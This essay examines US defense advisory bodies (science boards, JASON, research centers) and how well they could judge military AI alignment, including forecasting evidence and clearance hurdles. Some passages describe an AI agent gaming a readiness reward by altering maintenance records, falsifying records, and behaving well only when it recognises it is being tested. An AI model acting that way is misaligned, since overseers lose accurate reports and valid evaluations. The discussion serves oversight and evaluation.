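The Defense Science Board was created in 1956, after a commission on government reform urged the Pentagon to set up a standing committee of leading scientists to look for radically new weapons. In its later years the board had about 40 members, mostly with technical backgrounds. They worked in task forces on detailed studies, some during a summer session in southern California much like JASON's.

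The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring in ideas from business. The board had up to 20 members and tended to make broad recommendations instead of long studies, according to Aerospace America. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon adopted several of the board's recommendations, including a move to large-scale cloud computing and a set of ethical principles for military AI.

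The department adopted the AI principles in February 2020, about four months after the board proposed them. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is close to the question of whether an AI system will accept shutdown in the middle of a task. The board's access to senior officials probably helped it get this principle into policy so quickly. But the principle doesn't specify how to test whether a system meets it, and working that out would take the kind of technical work that JASON and the research centers do.

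On January 29, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was merging the two boards into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised "clear answers, not more bureaucracy." The Department of War said in a later release that the merged board would replace "competing recommendations" with faster and more coherent guidance.

Speed matters to an official who has to decide this month, but competing recommendations are useful on a subject that experts do not yet understand well, because they show that the answer is uncertain. NNSA learned more from having two rival laboratories estimate how long plutonium lasts than it would have from a single estimate.

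### The new board's members and work

Under its charter, filed on February 25, 2026, the new board can have up to 40 members. It takes written tasks from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering. Its members are unpaid, but the department still expects the board to cost $7.1 million a year, compared with the roughly $9 million a year that agencies have committed to JASON's contract.

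The under secretary also has a large say in who joins. According to the Department of War's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026), the under secretary asks staff and senior officials for names and reviews the shortlist with the defense secretary's White House liaison. The secretary or deputy then makes the appointments. Both parties have used this kind of political review. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, ordered the same consultation with the liaison.

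Officials may also change the membership to suit the work they assign. JASON took decades to add enough people from outside physics, whereas a defense secretary who wanted ten alignment researchers on this board could appoint them within months. The same power would let a secretary fill the board with people who already favored the program under review.

By May 2026 the department had named 33 members. It lists 15 with doctorates and eight with retired military ranks. Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman are former directors of DARPA, and Michael Anastasio is a former director of Los Alamos. The chairman, Milan Nikolich, works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and held a senior research post in the Pentagon from 2018 to 2020. People with these careers know how the department buys and uses technology, which a professor might need years to learn. They have also worked with many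 of the people and programs they may have to judge.

The board doesn't pay its members, and some of their other income may come from companies with an interest in defense spending. Members have to meet federal ethics requirements, which can include disclosing their finances, and the board may not advise on individual purchases. These rules handle direct conflicts of interest better than general ones. An investor in military software could not use the board to recommend a particular contract, but could still argue that the department should buy more commercial software. In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren called for stronger standards on the Pentagon's boards, according to her office's *Warren Applauds Secretary Austin’s Decision to Suspend Dozens of Pentagon Advisory Boards* (2021).

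It is too early to judge the board's work. Congress had required its first studies, on the Pacific test site and on how the department delivers software. Aerospace America learned little else about its activities, and Michael's office did not answer the magazine's questions. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's website lists the use of generative AI among recent subjects, but that probably refers to its predecessors' work.

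### How defense secretaries removed board members

Between November 2020 and April 2025, three heads of the Pentagon removed large numbers of board members.

The removals began in November 2020, after President Trump lost the election. The Pentagon dropped 11 members of the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. Fox News' *Firings, resignations rock Pentagon in final weeks of Trump term* quoted a defense official who called this part of "long-considered changes." In December the Pentagon removed nine members of the Defense Business Board by form letter. Michael Bayer, the board's former chair, warned that "political loyalty tests" would make people less willing to serve, Navy Times (2020) reported.

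The replacements included Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, and Corey Lewandowski, who had managed Trump's 2016 campaign. The entrepreneur Steve Blank resigned from the business board in protest. Blank (2020) recalled that after several meetings he could not tell which party any of the other members belonged to. He also wrote that the administration was putting loyalists on every defense board, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described replacements on several. Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary who made many of these changes, now sits on the new science board.

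Austin went further in January 2021, suspending every board and dismissing all members appointed by the secretary or other defense officials. Officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Miller's late choices were part of the reason, but Austin also wanted to find out which boards were useful. Those dismissed included more than 30 of Miller's appointees, the members of the Defense Science Board, and many others whom nobody had accused of being political appointees.

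Starr, Kaufman and Liebermann (2021), in *Defense secretary dismisses hundreds of members of Pentagon advisory boards*, counted 42 boards. However, Austin kept the members of some, such as two boards of actuaries, and a few others had no members to dismiss. The review was slow, and up to a dozen boards, including the Defense Innovation Board, which had written the AI principles, were still waiting to learn whether they would continue.

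In March 2025 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, ordered a 45-day review of all the boards, which had to stop work during it. The officials responsible for each board had one page to explain how its advice had helped the country and fit the president's goals. On April 23 Hegseth dismissed the members, writing in the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes." His deputy could keep members who were needed for national security. The order did not cover boards whose members the president or Congress appoints, according to Maher's *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (2025).

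The Intercept (2025) noted that a fired aide had just criticized the policy board in an interview with the commentator Tucker Carlson. The interview may have affected the timing, but the review was ending that week anyway.

The three men gave different reasons, and Austin was partly undoing what Miller had done. Whatever the reasons, someone deciding whether to serve has to consider that a new secretary may dismiss everyone. The board keeps its charter and office, but its studies stop halfway, and the new members may know nothing about them. JASON, by contrast, lost its contract in 2019 but kept its members, who could resume work as soon as another agency paid.

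The effect on candor is harder to judge. Members who expect to leave with the current secretary have little reason to hold back, but appointments to the new board come up for renewal every year, which gives members who want to stay a reason to be less candid.

### Whether a law would protect the board

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a defense bill for fiscal 2027, would require the secretary to "establish and maintain" the merged board. It would raise the membership limit to 50 and require at least four meetings a year, but the board would still advise only when officials gave it a task. Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defense bill on December 8, 2026. Congress still had to pass that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act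 for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which also has a section writing the board into law.

Such a law would stop a secretary from letting the charter expire. It would do little to protect the members, because under the Senate's text the department would still appoint them and decide each year whether to keep them. Austin's 2021 order removed secretary-appointed members even from many boards that Congress had required by law, including the Reserve Forces Policy Board. In April 2026 the president's personnel office fired members of the National Science Board, which Congress had created to oversee the National Science Foundation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*, reported that they learned of it by e-mail.

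### What research centers can do

A federal agency may sponsor a research center to meet a long-term need that neither its own staff nor an ordinary contractor could meet as well. Under federal procurement rules, the center gets unusual access to government records and to suppliers' confidential data. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with companies. Each contract lasts up to five years, and before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center.

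The centers do different kinds of work. RAND, which began by advising the Air Force, studies strategy, costs and personnel. The Institute for Defense Analyses, JASON's first home, evaluates weapons and tests. MITRE's engineers help agencies specify complicated systems and make the parts work together. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs, designs and builds prototypes such as radars and satellite sensors.

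Lincoln's first big project shows why permanent staff matter. In 1951, Lincoln began designing an air defense network in which computers would combine reports from radars across North America. Its engineers spent most of the decade developing the computers, writing the software and testing both with real aircraft. JASON's members might have found a flaw in the design in one summer, but they could not have built the network. MITRE split off from Lincoln in 1958 to help the Air Force put the network into service.

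Monitoring a military AI system would also take this kind of sustained work. Someone would have to repeat the same tests after every update, keep the results, and investigate odd behavior, for months if necessary. A research center could assign a team to do that, but JASON's members return to their universities by September.

The disadvantage is that each center depends on one main client. A center that loses its main sponsor may have to lay off staff who have no tenured post to return to. Centers can also have a direct interest in what the government decides. When the director of Los Alamos argued in 2021 for making new plutonium pits immediately, his laboratory was one of the two planned production sites. He may have been sincere, but officials had good reason to want JASON's view as well.

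Researchers at centers that depend on Pentagon funding sometimes still deliver unwelcome findings. Seymour Deitchman was on the staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses when he wrote his unwelcome 1966 paper on attrition in Vietnam. The Pentagon depends on the centers too, and has some reason to tolerate such reports, because it could not quickly replace engineers who have worked on its radars for decades. A center's contract also covers many projects, so one critical report is unlikely to end it.

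### Evidence on whose advice is better

Nobody seems to have systematically compared the accuracy or independence of all three forms. In the RAND study *Reimagining Defense Advisory Boards*, Weinbaum, Myers and Shelton (2022) examined only boards, interviewing 16 current and former defense officials. They concluded that a board does best when the secretary cares deeply about the problem, the department cannot solve it alone, and the question is specific enough for members to understand what officials want.

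The interviews are good evidence of what officials find useful, but they can't establish whether the boards' advice was correct. The Office of the Secretary of Defense paid for the study, so a center was advising its client on how to manage other advisers. One recommendation was to let a board suspend its work when the senior official it serves is not interested. This would save time and money, since a board that nobody listens to accomplishes little. But an official who isn't interested in a danger may be the one who most needs a warning about it, and a suspended board couldn't provide one.

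Former board members also thought that a board's impact depended heavily on the official at the top. Will Roper, who served on the Defense Innovation Board from 2022 to 2025, told Aerospace America that boards could be "hugely impactful" or "a complete nothing burger." He thought this depended on things Congress can't legislate, such as the members' effort and whether leaders welcomed the advice.

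The study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam allows a rough comparison of JASON with a research center, RAND. The four Jasons who wrote it found a serious flaw in RAND's war games. They could not have run such games themselves in the time they had, so their criticism depended on RAND's work, and they relied on another RAND estimate for their own calculations.

The work on plutonium was a better-organized version of the same relationship, and neither the laboratories nor JASON's members could have done the other's part. An appointed board could add a regular route to the defense secretary, which both lack, although a board that reports through an under secretary depends on that official to pass its advice on.

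This arrangement works best if no single official controls all the advisers, but the Senate bill would move the Pentagon toward such control. It would transfer responsibility for JASON's contract from the acquisition and sustainment office to the research and engineering office, which let the contract lapse in 2019. Other agencies' share of JASON's overhead would become negotiable, which could leave the research and engineering office paying most of the overhead again. The final defense bill also has a section on JASON's advisory role.

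The under secretary for research and engineering already chooses most of the new board's subjects, and the under secretary's office is Lincoln Laboratory's main sponsor. An under secretary who did not want to hear about a weakness in a military AI system could avoid asking any of them. NNSA and the intelligence agencies could still order JASON studies, but they would have little reason to ask about an air force's maintenance software.

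## JASON's 2017 study of AI and whether generalists can judge alignment

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON whether anyone could trust AI systems to do what people wanted. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON's answer, is the most direct evidence of how such a group would handle AI alignment. JASON warned that engineers did not know how to verify the new AI systems, which is still a serious problem. It also thought that deep learning, the technique behind those systems, would contribute little to general AI, but within ten years deep learning had produced the closest thing to general AI that anyone has built.

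### The questions and the briefings

David Han, a basic-research official in the sponsor's office, arranged briefings on June 27, June 28 and July 6, 2016. The study lists 17 briefers. Nine were academics, seven worked for the government, and only one, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company. The last on the list was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was already warning publicly that advanced AI could be hard to control. His talk was called "Prospects for General Intelligence."

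All the briefings were unclassified, and none covered the department's own AI development projects. The study therefore made no use of the members' clearances. It is evidence of how well they worked as generalists, but not of what access to classified information would have added.

The sponsor wanted an explanation of recent advances for readers with technical training but no background in computing. It also wanted to know how these advances related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and what basic research the department should support. The statement of work included four questions:

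- Had researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge of every kind? JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." Progress was enormous but came one subject at a time.
- Had they made enough progress on reasoning and planning in large, uncertain settings? Deep learning worked in some of these, notably self-driving cars, but the members did not think this came from any general intelligence.
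- Did scientists understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that would earn users' trust, or that could represent users' goals? The members said no to the first part and saw considerable potential in the second.
- Could anyone verify AI agents well enough "to ensure that these systems do what we want them to do"? The members answered that verification was immature and that the department had a considerable opportunity to improve it.

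The fourth question referred to a January 2015 open letter on AI whose signers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The question is close to what researchers now call alignment. JASON answered it directly in two sentences, but also wrote a chapter on why verification is difficult.

### What the members got right

Deep learning trains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, on examples until its outputs match the right answers. By 2016 such networks had beaten people at some image recognition tasks and at the board game Go. JASON's members pointed out that the military also needs systems to be reliable, maintainable, accountable and hard to attack. They called these qualities the "ilities" and judged deep learning weak on them.

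They gave a mathematical reason. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of 3 million numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3 million dimensions. Training uses examples that occupy a tiny fraction of this space to divide it into regions, such as "panda" and "gibbon." The boundaries between the regions are too intricate to inspect, so nobody can list in advance the pictures that the network will get wrong.

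In one experiment they described, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The experimenters calculated which change to the pixels would shift the classification most directly toward "gibbon" and added a faint version of it, at a weight of 0.007. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

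The members drew several practical conclusions that have held up well. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably give different answers in rare cases. Average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, because some errors are much worse than others and it is hard to anticipate them all. Testers should therefore look for weaknesses outside the range of expected behavior. Most models need periodic retraining, and the department's purchasing rules would have to allow for that. The members also suggested making the network one component of a larger system whose other parts supervise it.

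JASON was also right that, increasingly, only large organizations with huge sets of data and "large farms of GPUs," the chips used for training, could do the leading research. Its members expected AI, some of it from commercial developers, to be integral to most future defense systems. By July 2026 two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

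Specialists supplied much of this material. Some of the illustrations came from Norvig's briefing, and machine learning engineers had already published a warning about the hidden drawbacks of systems that nobody fully understood. The members' own contribution was to tell an enthusiastic customer that the problem was a "potential roadblock" to using AI in the military, especially in lethal systems. That is a useful service, and the one JASON's supporters usually say it provides.

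### Where they went wrong

In their introduction, the members wrote that most computer scientists considered the supposed existential threats from AI "at best uninformed." They saw no sign of a revolution in AGI like the one in deep learning, and they thought deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly." In their view, the autonomous weapons of the time were "not even a small step" toward machines that set their own goals. They recommended that the department spend only modestly on AGI and put more money into AI that assists people.

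By 2026 a single deep learning model could write software, translate, analyze pictures and do research in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The same technique had become steadily more general as developers trained larger networks on more data, whereas JASON's members had expected progress to continue one subject at a time.

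The remark about existential threats is harder to judge. The people the members dismissed had mostly warned about systems more capable than those of 2016, or even of 2026, so the absence of a catastrophe does not show who was right. But the members dismissed them because they believed, wrongly, that the fast-moving parts of AI research were not leading toward AGI.

JASON seems to have made the mistake by equating AGI with the work of the researchers who used the name. It described AGI as a small research area within the part of AI that deals with knowledge representation and reasoning. The members judged several related approaches, such as machines modeled on human thought, to be "on the sidelines." They were probably right about those approaches, and right not to want the department to spend heavily on them. But the slow progress of the people trying to build AGI showed only that their methods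 weren't working, and another method might still produce it.

The members came close to seeing this. They included a street scene in which a computer could pick out the people, tell how one was standing and recognize that another was playing an accordion, but could not discuss whether the bystander was going to put money in the musician's tip bag. They added that it was "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so with enough data on human activities. They also noted that each success in AI moved the boundary between AI and AGI, but none of this affected their recommendation.

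JASON's members also did not expect training to grow as much as it did. In 2016 developers sized their networks to train in at most two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. The members calculated that doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the computation needed for training, and they looked mainly to better chip designs and more efficient networks for future gains. Developers pursued both, but they also bought far more chips.

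For alignment, the most serious omission is in the section on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for a higher score. The members' example was a program that learned to play 43 Atari video games, using only the pixels on the screen to maximize the displayed score. They did not consider what would happen if such a program found a way to raise the score without doing what its designers wanted. An agent rewarded for aircraft readiness can fail this way by altering the maintenance records. This requires only a badly chosen target and enough ability to exploit it, even if the agent has no goals or intentions of its own. Because the members associated dangerous goals with AGI, they treated the problem as science fiction when it belonged in their chapter on reliability.

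JASON's errors about progress included excessive optimism as well as excessive caution. The study's summary describes self-driving cars as "limited less by technology than by policy." A later chapter says that the cars' performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and that comparable military vehicles would take at least a decade of challenging work. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the later one was more accurate.

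### How much of this the sponsor invited

The sponsor asked about what researchers had achieved by 2016, not what they would achieve by 2026, and "no" was a defensible answer. The statement of work also described general intelligence as a combination of acquiring knowledge, representing it, reasoning and communicating. That definition pointed the members toward looking for AGI in research on the architecture of thinking machines, and at least one briefer, John Laird of the University of Michigan, spoke on that subject.

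The restriction to unclassified basic research did more damage. It steered the study toward universities, although the members themselves found that the leading work was moving to companies. Only one of their 17 briefers came from a company. Han arranged the briefings, so the imbalance was partly the sponsor's doing. But the members could have asked to hear from more companies, since the last briefing was on July 6, about a month before the summer study ended, and the study was not published until January.

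JASON's members chose the word "uninformed" themselves. Their sponsor had treated the open letter as a reason to ask a serious question. The members supported their view by quoting a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind." A threat can be real without being imminent, but the members dropped that distinction in their own sentence. The same passage quotes Hawking and Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Russell, an AI researcher who had just briefed the group, appears elsewhere in the study as the designer of a system for telling nuclear tests from earthquakes.

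Many specialists would have agreed with JASON at the time. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quoted Andrew Owen Martin, the secretary of a society for AI research, as saying of AGI that "it's not even possible." Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who co-founded an institute concerned with existential threats, agreed that they were unlikely in the near term, though he thought autonomous weapons were an urgent problem. JASON's members took a more moderate view than Martin's. They adopted the majority opinion of the field and stated it with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

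JASON's 1979 climate work also relied on specialists' published results, and that worked well because the physics was sound. In 2016 the specialists had excellent methods for building neural networks but no tested theory of what larger networks could do. JASON's members learned the methods quickly and seem to have adopted the field's expectations too.

Readers could take opposite messages from the study. Motherboard ran a headline about humanity being safe, while the Federation of American Scientists, which published the first account of the study, called the difficulty of validating AI a major obstacle for the Defense Department. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard that officials read and carefully considered all of JASON's recommendations, but did not say which of this study's recommendations they meant to follow.

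### Why alignment is harder to judge than warheads or climate

Alignment has no agreed measure like the margins and uncertainties in JASON's nuclear studies. A developer can report how often a model lied or disobeyed in a set of tests, but specialists may disagree about whether the tests cover the situations that matter.

A hypothetical example shows where general scientific skill helps and where it is not enough. If an AI agent falsifies a record in 1 percent of its tasks, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests without doing so is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. An evaluator who sees 300 clean tests can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Any statistician could check this, and could add that showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests.

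The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. But models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when studying how plutonium ages. If the agent recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 30 of the 300 are informative, and the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its behavior in use. Interpreting the result therefore requires estimating how many tests the agent recognized, which takes detailed knowledge of how developers trained it.

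Companies hold much of that knowledge. Developers know what they trained a model on, which tests it failed and what they changed afterward. A military customer may see only the finished product and a summary. JASON's members also had to rely on the weapons laboratories for data, but the government owned the data and could order the laboratories to share it. A company can refuse to share its data or release only favorable results.

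Outsiders also cannot simply ask the specialists, because the specialists disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a three-year survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, found that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but differed widely on their speed and scale. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that similar disagreement first made the psychologist Philip Tetlock doubt political experts in the 1980s, when highly respected analysts could not agree on how the cold war was going.

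This disagreement is also a reason to consult generalists. If specialists can't settle a question among themselves, someone who can follow the reasoning and has no stake in the outcome may be the best available judge of which arguments are coherent. Many AI specialists work for a developer, hope to, or have built a career on a particular view of the risk. JASON's professors are mostly free of these interests. They also learn fast. By the end of the 2016 study, they could explain to an outsider, with derivations, how a network learns and why its errors are so hard to foresee.

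### What forecasting contests show

Researchers have compared specialists' and generalists' forecasts about AI, but not their judgments about alignment. The generalists are usually superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Earlier research found no clear advantage for either group. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, subject specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field, but forecasting skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another.

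The largest test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to predict dangers to humanity and try to persuade one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that they were supposed to converge on good predictions but didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Four of them concerned what AI could do, and on all four AI did better than either group had expected. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

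| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the specialists gave these outcomes a 24.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 9.7 percent, a large difference in the specialists' favor. But scores on all four tests rose with the same underlying technology, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

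The results on climate technology are another reason for caution, because they suggest that some of the specialists' advantage on AI may have been ordinary optimism about new technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable power. They expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that existing trends would continue.

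In a smaller forecasting contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, both machine learning specialists and superforecasters badly underestimated how well AI would score on tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year the specialists had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low. This counts against the idea that able generalists quickly catch up, at least when they follow the field from a distance.

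The superforecasters later moved closer to the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap. On some questions the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the specialists. Their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, against the specialists' 2050. But by then anyone could see what the models could do, and a military needs some of its advice on AI before the results are public.

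Specialist knowledge did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, which was nearly 30 years too late. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

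That last finding is a problem for the view that the best adviser is the one with no stake. The company leaders had the strongest motive to exaggerate, yet they were closest, probably because they had seen unreleased models and knew what their companies were about to build. In this field, people with good evidence tend to have a financial interest too. An outside body with real access to developers might get the evidence without the financial interest, but JASON had no such access for its 2016 study.

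People who merely followed the field closely also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI but few with more than five years. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. They were also close on most of the other tests, but their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. They had volunteered through an AI newsletter and social media, so they were not typical, but the result suggests that close attention can partly make up for a lack of seniority.

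They did worse at predicting what AI would do in the world. They expected three leading companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high," which it did. Advising on alignment is more like answering these questions than predicting a test score, because a military wants to know what a system will do in service.

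The clearest success for generalists was on that kind of question. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results were in. The median virologist predicted that 40 percent of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16 percent. In fact, 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those without AI, a difference that could easily have been chance.

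The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the most about the work. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, while superforecasters tend to ask how often such attempts succeed. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. Still, an adviser who hears that a new safeguard will make a military AI system obedient could benefit from some of the superforecasters' skepticism.

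The forecasters also reached agreement more easily than participants in the 2022 tournament, who had mostly exchanged arguments. After they learned the result and saw one another's predictions, their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak moved into a much narrower range. A good experiment may bring advisers closer to agreement than another week of discussion would, which matters for a group like JASON that trusts argument so much.

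None of these contests tested what JASON does. The forecasters had no private briefings, could not question developers and did not have a summer to work through the evidence together. Forecasting well is also different from judging whether a safety test is valid. And the 2022 tournament's results are of little use to a sponsor choosing alignment advisers for the largest questions, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about long-term risks.

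General forecasting skill may not stay scarce for much longer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. If programs can supply the outside view cheaply, the case for paying a group of cleared scientists depends more on their access to secret evidence and their ability to question the people who produced it.

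The contests also suggest an easy way to improve on the 2017 study, which is to attach a probability to each judgment about the future and name the result that would change it. The members could have used their example of the musician's tip bag, telling the sponsor that they would reconsider their view of AGI if a deep learning system learned to discuss such a scene sensibly. Commercial models were doing so by the mid-2020s, which would have given the department a specific reason to ask JASON back.

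## Recruiting and clearing people who understand frontier AI

JASON's members learned how deep learning worked in one summer but misjudged where it was heading. A body that advised militaries on alignment would therefore want some members who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Few people do this work, and citizenship requirements, clearance delays, pay and conflicts of interest would rule out or deter some of them.

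### How many people work on alignment

The available headcounts cover AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The technical group had been growing by about 21 percent a year, so it may have passed 700 in 2026. These figures are rough because they come from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and a good deal of guesswork.

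Only about 90 of the 600 worked at the big AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. That count is probably too low. Olson (2026) made a separate estimate in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes the column, gives the estimate as roughly 373 full-time safety staff, about 200 of them at OpenAI, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The difference between 15 and 200 at OpenAI is too large to be a counting error, so the two estimates must use different definitions of safety work. The companies employ somewhere between 15 and 40 percent of the field, depending on the definition.

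Most of the field therefore works outside the companies, which makes independent advisers easier to find. But these people usually haven't seen unreleased models or the tests those models failed.

A body that copied JASON's preference for tenured professors would have far fewer people to choose from. The 2025 count includes about a dozen groups at American universities with roughly 100 people in total, most of them probably students. The count leaves out professors who work on alignment only some of the time, so the real pool is larger, but still small compared with the thousands of physicists JASON could choose from.

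An advisory body would need only a few of these people, and only for short periods. Fifteen specialists each working six weeks a year would take less than two person-years annually from alignment research.

### Citizenship

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, states in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that non-US citizens do not qualify for a security clearance. It can instead issue a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a noncitizen see information up to the Secret level for one program or project and expires when that work ends.

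This exception is rare. The candidate must have an unusual skill or urgently needed expertise, and the government must generally show that nobody with a clearance is available, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*. A leading alignment researcher could plausibly meet both conditions, and a single summer study looks a lot like a specific project. But the contractor must first get an export license or an official decision that it may disclose the information to a foreigner. The candidate then goes through the investigation normally used for Top Secret but gets access only to Secret material, and can see information supplied by an allied government only if that government agrees in writing.

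Nobody seems to have published the share of leading AI researchers who lack US citizenship. By the think tank MacroPolo's count, well under half of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. This is only a rough guide to citizenship, since many of the others have probably become citizens. Some alignment researchers work for organizations based in London. Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organization Apollo Research all have their headquarters there, and together they account for about a sixth of the technical staff in the 2025 count. A British advisory body could recruit many of these researchers more easily than an American one could.

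### Waiting for a clearance

In mid-2026, a contractor's new Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers. Starting the case took 20 days, investigating took 97 and deciding took 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. At the Top Secret average, a specialist who applied on October 15 would be cleared on June 15, about when JASON's summer study begins. A specialist whom a sponsor first approached in January would probably miss that summer's study.

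Published waiting times are hard to compare because, until recently, officials mostly reported only the fastest 90 percent of cases. By that older measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows investigations for Top Secret and similar positions falling from 157 days to 60. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that the same council put the government-wide time for a complete Top Secret case at 205 days. Investigations seem to have become faster, but DCSA's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

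Government agencies have the same trouble with their own recruits. In September 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). DCSA hopes AI will help, and uses it to make many small decisions that it then passes to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if AI eliminated the investigation stage, the average Top Secret applicant would still wait nearly five months, because officials now take longer to decide a case than to investigate it.

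### Grounds for refusal

Clearance refusals are uncommon. Jones reports in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that the Pentagon's adjudication office recorded 1,810 denials and revocations in 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021, or about 0.2 percent. Jones warns against treating this as the refusal rate for applicants, because the total includes other kinds of background check. Some intelligence agencies have been stricter. In 2015 the CIA refused 8.5 percent of initial cases and the National Security Agency refused 6.1 percent.

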